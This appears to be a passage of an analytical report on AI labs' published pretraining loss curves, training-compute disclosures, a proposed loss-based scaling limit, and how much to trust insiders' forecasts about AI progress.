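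$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and $e^{0.99}$ is about 2.7, so on average its predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, which is equivalent to a choice among 2.1 tokens.

Small differences in loss add up over a long text. The unreleased model in OpenAI's chart has a loss of 0.732, only 0.029 below Astra's, but it would give a typical 100-token passage about 18 times the probability that Astra does.

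OpenAI measured every model on code from its own internal codebase. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement, but a model is unlikely to have memorised code that never left the company. The notes *GPT 4.5* quote OpenAI staff calling this their best test of the kind and joking that "a model is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.

The table combines loss figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on both labs' charts. The last column gives any score Anthropic published for the model on the AECI, its capability index.

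| OpenAI model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Late 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data, excluding the unreleased model, and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports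 that the loss fell four to ten times as fast in the second period as in the first, depending on how METR fitted the trend.

Part of the flat stretch may come from a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. GPT-4o used a newer tokenizer than GPT-4 did. If the new one split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more of the text, and a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement of almost 6%. Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the whole graph might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of code to test on. OpenAI switched to GPT-4o's tokenizer in 2024, so the switch can't explain the steep fall two years later.

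GPT-4.5, the model behind the 2024 reports of a stall, had the lowest loss of the flat years. Loss rose again with o3. OpenAI could therefore pretrain a better model than most of those it sold, and loss stayed flat partly because it chose to build cheaper ones.

OpenAI has not published the numbers needed to tell whether GPT-4.5 fell short of its forecast. Suppose, ignoring the tokenizer, that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's computing power and that $\alpha$ is 0.05. If the floor is 0.6, the scaling law predicts a loss of 0.876, exactly what OpenAI measured. If the floor is 0.3, it predicts 0.844, and the run fell clearly short. Pachocki cites the unknown floor as a difficulty with using loss.

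People also disagree about what the steep fall in 2026 means. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied all the research it had accumulated in the meantime. It cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this is right, the loss fell quickly because OpenAI was catching up, and the fall should slow once the company has used up the backlog. The earlier plateau would also have been real at OpenAI, but caused by problems the company could fix.

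### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published losses going back to the first Claude model. He also included three internal models that the company had not released. 机器之心 gives these values:

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
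| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Late 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
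| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's training loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.025 a year from then until Mythos Preview. From April to November 2026 it fell at a rate of about 0.04 a year. That rate is slightly too high because April is when Mythos Preview was announced, while November is another model's internal date. Counting from February, when staff began using Mythos Preview, gives about 0.035 a year.

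METR also thinks Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, but finds the change less clear than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was relatively flat.

The internal model with the lowest loss is the most capable one Anthropic uses, and it scored 6.9 AECI points above Fable 5.2. That lead equals six months of progress at the company's older trend of 13.6 points a year, or about three months at the faster pace METR estimated.

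Outsiders can also use these scores to check part of what METR had concluded from mostly redacted evidence. The AECI rose by 16.4 points between Fable 5 in June and the internal model in November, while the older trend would have added about six. Even if we count from February, when staff began using a model of the same class as Fable 5, the older trend would have added only about ten. Single scores are uncertain by a few points, but a rise this large is hard to explain if Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and progress then returned to its old pace.

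Each lab measured loss on its own text and in its own units, so the curves don't show which lab pretrains better models, even though Anthropic's losses look far lower than OpenAI's. A loss of 0.90 per token, for example, becomes 0.225 per character if tokens average four characters. GPT-4o and Anthropic's best internal model could have the same reported loss purely because of the units.

Expressing the falls in loss as percentages removes the difference in units. From Claude 1 and GPT-4, both released in March 2023, to November 2026, Anthropic's loss fell 28% and OpenAI's fell 20%, counting unreleased models. Nearly all of OpenAI's fall came after GPT-5.2, whereas more than two-thirds of Anthropic's had happened by the time it announced Mythos Preview. The timing of the falls can be compared fairly, but their total sizes can't, because some kinds of text leave more room for improvement than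 others.

A common test would solve this. Magic, a company that builds coding models, compared its models with those of the Chinese lab DeepSeek on the same private code, measuring loss per byte so that differences between tokenizers would not affect the comparison. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build such a dataset for all the frontier labs.

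### Where loss and capability part

OpenAI's training loss hardly changed between GPT-4o and o3, but the AECI rose from 127 to 149. At the older trend, that 22-point rise would have taken more than a year and a half. Employees had reportedly called o1 "GPT-4o with reasoning", and the nearly identical losses fit that description.

Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet gained 10.5 points between them while their loss stayed at 0.279. The matching losses suggest that Anthropic built all three on the same pretrained model, or on very similar ones. Further RL doesn't change the published loss, because that loss describes the model before RL. Letting a model write out its reasoning doesn't reduce its perplexity either, according to overfeed.news' summary of Pachocki's post.

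Judging models by loss works worst for GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Judged by pretraining alone, OpenAI regressed in the spring of 2025, even though its best available model became much more capable in those months.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. A lower loss is good evidence that the lab has a stronger model to build on, but a flat loss is poor evidence that its products have stopped improving. In late 2025, an OpenAI employee who looked only at the loss curve would have had better grounds than any outsider for declaring a plateau in pretraining. But the employee would have been badly wrong to conclude that test scores had plateaued too, because they had started rising faster in 2024 while the loss barely moved.

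The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster but METR found no matching change in the ECI or in its own capability index, the MCI. Three METR researchers suggested a reason in a research note on December 5. They think models also differ in how well they use many output tokens to work through a problem. Progress in this skill can raise test scores when the loss hardly changes, and the balance between this skill and pretraining has varied among OpenAI's models. METR describes such notes as unfinished work that gets less review than its reports.

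If the hypothesis is right, gains from RL could have slowed in 2026 just as pretraining improved, and the public index would still have risen steadily. An outsider would need both the training loss and a score taken after RL to notice the change.

For the AECI comparisons, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration. This could distort a comparison between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but it matters less for the cases above, which compare models from a single lab.

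### The computing power behind Claude

On the day Kaplan published the curve, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), some of these models had advanced the frontier, and some had used considerably fewer operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that the figure covers RL as well as pretraining.

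Outsiders had often estimated more, and they had relied on such estimates as a substitute for the losses they could not see. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* describes how Epoch AI works out a figure when a lab does not report one. One of its two main methods starts with the chips, how fast they are, how long they ran and how much of their capacity the lab used. A commenter in *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* did this for GPT-4.5, assuming 100,000 chips that together perform $10^{20}$ operations a second and run at 40% of capacity for three months:

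$$10^{20} \times 0.4 \times 7.9 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 3 \times 10^{26}$$

Every number on the left is an assumption. If the lab used half as many chips as assumed, for half as long, the estimate is four times too high.

An error of that size seems to have occurred with Claude. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of this kind, had guessed that Anthropic used $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations to pretrain its Opus 4 models. Replying to backslashN, he considered what would have to change if the true figure was a quarter of that, and revised his assumptions about the model's size, the number format and the amount of training data. According to Our World in Data, the computing power used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a fourfold error equals about eleven months of growth.

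Even a correct estimate would not show how much better a model was, because labs keep finding ways to reach the same loss with less computing power. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports a training run that matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro before any RL, used about a fiftieth of the operations, and cost around \$0.5 million. An outsider who compared the two training runs by size would have expected Magic's model to be far worse. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in capability over the past few years, so loss is now a much better indicator of a model's ability than the total number of operations. He thought a lab could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding $10^{26}$ operations in a single run.

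This disclosure weakens the case that shortages of chips, power or money will cause a plateau. A shortage could still slow progress, because labs also need computing power for experiments, synthetic data and RL. Kaplan called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But if the largest training runs stopped growing for a while, that would no longer be good evidence that models had stopped improving.

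The statement covers only "most" of the year's models, and Nesov pointed out that Mythos and Fable could have used more than $10^{26}$ operations. It also does not cover other labs. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors but has not seen their data. Epoch estimates that GPT-6 Astra used about $9.4 \times 10^{26}$ operations, but it has no estimate for about half of the models it lists as notable, including many of the newest. Anthropic also did not match each loss to the computing power that produced it.

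### How a limit on loss would change the evidence

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses as part of a proposal that labs adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. Loss suits this purpose in some ways, since it summarises many abilities in one number, is harder to saturate than an ordinary benchmark, and is available before RL begins. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, which is not far below the unreleased model's 0.732.

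Kaplan supports sharing the data but objects to a limit based on loss alone. His first objection is that loss doesn't measure the gains from RL, so such a limit could have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

He also argues that a lab could make its loss look worse with almost no downside, by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or letting the format of the test data drift away from what the model has learned. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so they would not complain. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because the formula takes the logarithm of a zero probability, but the model could still be extremely capable. Labs have little reason to do any of this now, but a limit would give them one. Outsiders could then trust a high loss only if auditors had looked at the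 training code and data.

Kaplan's third objection is that labs would respond by doing more intense RL on smaller pretrained models, which he considers less safe. They might even move some ordinary text prediction into the RL stage, where the limit would not apply. The loss curve would then flatten while the models kept improving, much as it did at OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

A lab's curve can also flatten because the lab delays training. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If Anthropic's loss stops falling for a while in 2027, outsiders will have to account for that delay before calling it a plateau.

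## How well insiders have forecast and how far to trust what they say

Most people will never study a lab's loss curve, so they judge where AI is heading partly by what lab employees predict. Some of those predictions are now old enough to check.

### Two predictions from inside the labs

In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in "three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all code, though programmers would still have to decide what to build. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025), Fortune's article on the interview, changed Amodei's "may" to "will" in a photo caption.

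Six months later, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. But in October Amodei told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the company's code, and Amodei replied "on many teams".

In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt checked the claim using public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff. He concluded that AI wrote about half of the lines merged into the company's shared code. A minority of teams had reached 90%. With throwaway scripts included, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, but few listeners would have understood the claim to include them.

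Greenblatt also estimated how much the miss should count against Amodei. He read the forecast as giving about a 65% chance of success within six months, and therefore a 35% chance of failure. Someone who had put the chance of failure at 80% would have given the actual outcome 2.3 times as much probability (0.80/0.35). Forecasters measure such a lead in bits, each a factor of two, and this lead is 1.2 bits. Greenblatt thought he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit. That is a reason to trust Amodei's dates somewhat less, but a single miss of this size can't show that he is a bad forecaster.

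The prediction came true at Anthropic about a year late. In June 2026 The Next Web reported that Claude wrote 80% of the company's code. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) cites a securities filing for its figure. The milestone came 15 to 18 months after the prediction, slightly later than the 9 to 15 months Greenblatt had expected.

OpenAI's best-known forecast was a goal that Sam Altman announced on a livestream in October 2025. He said the company was aiming for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first part. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled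 researcher a few days.

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had met the goal "according to its own metrics". OpenAI's definition also leaves out how often the system must succeed. A month after the announcement, OpenAI's agents still failed at about two-thirds of tasks that take four to eight hours when nobody stepped in, and they presumably failed more often at tasks of several days. An agent that sometimes completes a task of several days with help fits the definition, though a manager might not be satisfied with a human intern who had that record.

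A company also has more control over a goal than over a forecast, because it can move staff and computing power towards the goal and decide what counts as reaching it. But OpenAI could hardly have declared success if its agents had stopped improving in late 2025, so the announcement is some evidence against a plateau in real work. OpenAI's next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Outsiders could judge much more easily whether it had met that goal if OpenAI said in advance which tasks the system must complete and how reliably.

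Insiders have both underestimated and overestimated progress. Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's Olympiad model, had thought a gold medal in 2025 was very unlikely. Staff at several labs had expected more from the larger models of 2024 than they got.

### Outside forecasters who expected less

In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), published at the start of April, Greenblatt estimated that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast. He estimated that they made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only one input. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the whole year.

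METR's November estimate for Anthropic was much higher. If the pace is twice the old one and would have been 1.2 times without AI's help, AI contributes a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. At the bottom of METR's range, the overall pace is 1.3 times the old one. If AI still causes 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.06 times, so AI contributes a factor of 1.3/1.06, or about 1.2, which is inside Greenblatt's range. His forecast was probably too low, but METR's evidence doesn't rule it out.

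He had already admitted to underestimating AI on tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected models to manage such tasks at about four times the length METR's measure implied, but in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) he revised that to around 20 times and thought more than 100 times plausible. He had also expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, but now expected it to be faster.

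The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, changed its forecasts more abruptly. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that a lab would value above all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Less than three months later, they and three colleagues all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless labs deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

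METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Their most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up from AI of 1.7 times or more by November. They then estimated the arrival date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
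| Extend the rise in automation at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research gain from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs that reach 1.7 times in November | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most depend on data from Anthropic and several depend on METR's interpretation of it. The full model gives the earliest date because it lets AI keep speeding up its own development. It gives a later date if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. Lifland and colleagues tried to work out why their model had been so wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They were right to revise their forecast, but a model that had just failed for reasons they couldn't firmly identify is a weak basis for a new date.

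In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra chose ten tasks that AI might manage by the end of the year. She thought it had an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks and a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. Her separate forecasts for software already looked much too conservative by early March, as she acknowledged. In August she scored the ten tasks in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) and judged that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. AI was far ahead of her forecast in mathematics and roughly on track in video and practical organisation, but it was nowhere near able to plan a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to favour AI. Even so, people whose views she respected had told her in January that she was probably too optimistic about AI's abilities.

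### What surveys and tournaments found

Individual cases can mislead because people remember striking hits and misses. Forecasting tournaments avoid this by asking many people the same questions in advance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran one with 169 people, including experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their answers to 38 questions about AI and other risks that had resolved by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups were equally accurate.

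Both groups tended to expect too little of AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel about a set of hard programming problems, and the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five of the 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved three, so GPT-5.2 added only two. Even so, the score matched the median expert's forecast for 2030 about five years early.

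*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI solved one in September 2026 and proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, in November. The paper also reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what lab leaders were warning about. The leaders have so far been closer to the truth on mathematics and programming.

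These results do not score lab employees separately, so they don't show that lab employees forecast better than other experts. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) does report their forecasts as a group, alongside those of economists, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. Differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreement within each one. The median respondent in every group, including lab staff, expected large advances in AI by 2030 but annual economic growth of only about 2.5%. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. A chief executive's public statements are therefore a poor guide to what the company's staff expect. The forecasts are for 2030 and 2050, so nobody can yet say which group was right.

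Field and colleagues found a sharper divide on the narrower question of automating AI research. Most of the frontier-lab researchers they interviewed saw a fairly clear path to it, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would need new ideas. Developments over the following year better fit the lab researchers' view, though agents still contributed little to high-level planning, and the interview sample was small.

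### Why people misjudge how much AI helps them

Insiders know their own working day best, but people can be wrong even about that. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, with AI allowed on some tasks and not on others. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

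That result is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says newer data suggest that more recent models do speed developers up. METR could no longer measure by how much, because some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks that they expected AI to speed up. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save 20% of the total time, but if the developer withholds those four tasks, METR will measure no saving. Many developers had also begun to run agents on several tasks at once, so the time each task took no longer showed how much of the developer's own time it had used.

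METR's trial still matters because the labs rely on similar self-reports. Todd reports that the median Anthropic researcher in an informal February 2026 survey said Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, and that the average answer for Mythos Preview was four times. He doubted the absolute figures, partly because of the trial and partly because the heaviest AI users were the most likely to reply.

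Greenblatt suggested another reason why such answers tend to be too high. People tend to ask themselves how long their current work would take without AI, but they have changed what they work on since getting it. A researcher might spend half of a 40-hour week on work that AI can't help with, and the other half using AI to do dozens of small jobs that would have taken 200 hours by hand. Without AI, the same week's work would take 220 hours, which suggests a 5.5-fold gain. But the researcher would never have done most of those jobs by hand. If the jobs are worth only as much to the researcher as 44 hours of ordinary work, the whole week is worth 64 hours, and the real gain is 1.6-fold.

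Both figures describe the same week, and they differ by about as much as Greenblatt's estimate differs from many self-reports. A rise in self-reports from one model to the next is better evidence than their level, if staff exaggerate about equally each time. The rise in Anthropic's self-reports from two to four in two months suggests that Mythos Preview was a real improvement, though it doesn't show how large the gain was.

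### The case for deferring to insiders

Insiders are worth listening to mainly because they see results first. A former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people in the labs had "first-person experience of how fast things have gone" and had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Outsiders' scepticism can also have social causes. A professor in the study described scepticism as part of academic culture, and a PhD student said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, risked being treated as a crackpot.

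Mowshowitz argues that METR's findings should have surprised almost no one. People at OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying loudly that progress was speeding up, and he thinks readers should have assumed that the secret evidence supported them. That advice would have worked well in 2026, but a group that always predicts rapid progress will be right whenever it comes. Insiders had also expected major advances in 2024, when the advice would have worked less well.

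Some insiders have also said things that could hurt their employers. In September 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Two days later Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* points out that such people have the clearest view of AI's progress and the strongest incentives to keep racing.

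Critics reply that warnings can be good marketing. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, that companies present AI as so dangerous that only they can be trusted with it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, noted that technology firms' lobbyists often do the opposite of what the firms say in public, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. This is a good reason to discount an executive's warning when the company opposes rules that would act on it, but a much weaker reason to discount a warning from a researcher who gives up a job at the company.

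### The case against

Lab leaders need investors to believe in rapid progress. Barfield points out that their predictions help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware. Several of the more sceptical people interviewed by Field and colleagues said that labs have reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors instead of academic reviewers. Greenblatt thought that offhand remarks deserve the least trust when the speaker gains from them. Amodei stood to gain from calling his coding prediction true, since that made both his forecasting and AI progress look better.

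Staff without a fundraising role may still be a biased sample. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join companies that use them. If so, lab employees would have been more optimistic than academics even before seeing any secret results. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But they could be right even if AI keeps improving quickly for years without reaching AGI.

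Lambert (2026) argues in *Where I stand on RSI* that, regardless of who joins the labs, their competitive culture and that of San Francisco's AI scene amplify any concern about AI. Many employees were already anxious about the pace of progress in 2025, and then they watched thousands of agents do useful work around them. Lambert remembers similar alarm in 2023 and 2024 over risks that did not arrive when expected. But he allows that labs may have seen frightening breakthroughs they have not published, and he is very uncertain which explanation matters more.

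Lambert himself expects AI to help labs keep progress going without setting off an explosion, a view he calls "lossy self-improvement". He argues that the research AI can automate is too narrow, that each extra agent adds less than the one before, and that resource shortages and internal politics hold back much of the rest. After a week in San Francisco, Lambert (2026) suggested in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that top researchers expect AI to surpass them because they are watching models get dramatically better at engineering. He agrees that models will be superhuman at running large computing systems within a few years, but he expects this to make experiments much easier, not to change the nature of the models.

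If Lambert's explanation is right, insiders could be describing what they see accurately and still be drawing the wrong conclusions from it. METR's report, published a month later, is partly evidence against his explanation, because test scores were rising faster, not just code output. But those scores came from well-specified tasks, and Lambert expects the limits to be in broader abilities.

Insiders also disagree about dates. Lambert quotes three AI researchers asked on a podcast when AI would make their colleagues ten times as productive. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in about two years, while Charlie O'Neill said five to ten. The following month, Anthropic's staff reported an average 12-fold gain, so the researchers and the staff can't all have meant the same thing by productivity.

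In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) argues that responsible sceptics start by admitting that AI is improving fast. They don't deny that AI can do things it already does, confidently predict that it is about to hit a wall, or assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never reproduce. They can still doubt that AI will soon become superhuman at nearly everything and transform the world within a few years, because events that extreme are rare and predicting them requires strong evidence.

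Williams shares many of these doubts but thinks none of the arguments for them is conclusive. In his view, they show at most that the enthusiasts are wrong about speed and scale, so sceptics must take seriously the possibility that the enthusiasts are right, especially when governments make decisions. By his standard, someone in 2026 could reasonably doubt the AI Futures Project's dates, but not claim that progress had stopped.

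Arvind Narayanan, who had argued that insiders' forecasts deserved no special trust, said a few months later what evidence would change his mind. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation from April 2025, Cotra imagined seeing evidence from inside the labs, including their own randomised trials of productivity, logs of how staff used AI, and signs that AI was leading teams or moving large sums of money. Narayanan said this would "substantially change my views". He objected to taking insiders' word for it without such evidence. The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in the autumn of 2026 covered usage but included no randomised trials of productivity.

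### What a lab's silence means

Outsiders also have to interpret what labs don't say. The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that silence can reveal a lot when disclosure is free and anyone can check it.

Suppose a lab's latest result is worth between 0 and 100, and outsiders consider every value equally likely. If the lab stays silent, they might guess 50. Every lab with a result above 50 would then gain by publishing it. Once outsiders realise this, they know that a silent lab has a result below 50, and they lower their guess to 25. Labs with results between 25 and 50 now gain by publishing too. This continues until only the worst possible result is worth hiding, so outsiders should treat silence as a sign that the result is very bad.

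Robert Verrecchia changed one assumption in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983): publishing now has a cost, for instance because it helps competitors. If the cost is $c$ and labs stay silent below some value $t$, outsiders will value a silent lab at the average of that range, $t/2$. A lab exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

$$t - c = \frac{t}{2}, \qquad t = 2c$$

| Cost of publishing | Results that labs keep secret | Outsiders' best guess about a silent lab |
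|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the worst | 0 |
| 10 | Below 20 | 10 |
| 25 | Below 50 | 25 |
| 40 | Below 80 | 40 |
| 50 or more | All | 50 |

With a cost of 40, silence lowers the guess only from 50 to 40, and at 50 it reveals nothing at all.

AI labs have some information they can safely publish and some they have reason to keep secret. A lab loses little by publishing a standard benchmark score once the model is on sale, and outsiders can rerun the test. If a lab omits a score that all its rivals report, the score is probably poor. But a lab might hide even an excellent loss curve or training method, because publishing it could help competitors. Anthropic's redactions of METR's report are therefore weak evidence about whether the missing figures were impressive.

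Grossman and Milgrom's argument also holds only if the audience knows that the lab has something to report. Outsiders often don't know that an internal model exists, so they can't draw conclusions from a lab's silence about it. The audience must also agree on what counts as good news. If the pace of research doubles, investors may welcome it while regulators may see it as a reason to step in. So a lab could have reasons to stay silent about either a slowdown or a speed-up.

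### How much a statement should change your mind

The likelihood ratio from the GPT-5 example can also show how much a statement is worth. The following numbers are invented. Suppose an outsider gives even odds to the claim that a lab's research is speeding up. The lab's chief executive would boast about rapid progress with probability 0.95 if the claim were true and 0.8 if it were false. A specific statement that someone could check, and that would embarrass the lab if wrong, has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.15. After the boast, the outsider's belief should be

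$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.8} \approx 54\%$$

and after the specific statement it should be

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.15} = 80\%$$

The same numbers show what to make of silence:

| What the outsider hears | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A boast | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 54% |
| No boast | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 20% |
| A specific statement | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 | 80% |
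| No specific statement | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 32% |

An executive's boast about AI progress provides almost no evidence that progress is continuing, but it is a strong sign of trouble if the executive suddenly stops boasting. People learned little when Altman said "There is no wall" in 2024, because he would probably have said it whether or not progress was slowing.

Most of what insiders say in interviews is close to boasting. A figure given in an interview can be more informative, but in his exchange with Benioff, Amodei quickly went from "absolutely true" to "on many teams". Greenblatt said he believed precise claims in Anthropic's system cards because more people and procedures help prevent false ones. He wanted the company to use the cards to publish the share of its code that AI writes, with an exact definition.

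Securities filings have a similar advantage, because a company can face legal claims for misleading investors. The advantage is greatest for past facts, such as the share of code that Claude wrote in September. Filings also list many things that might happen, and companies have good legal reasons to include unlikely ones. Anthropic's statement in November that it "may imminently meet" its safety threshold is therefore stronger evidence than a promotional claim on a podcast, but weaker than a measured speed-up would have been.

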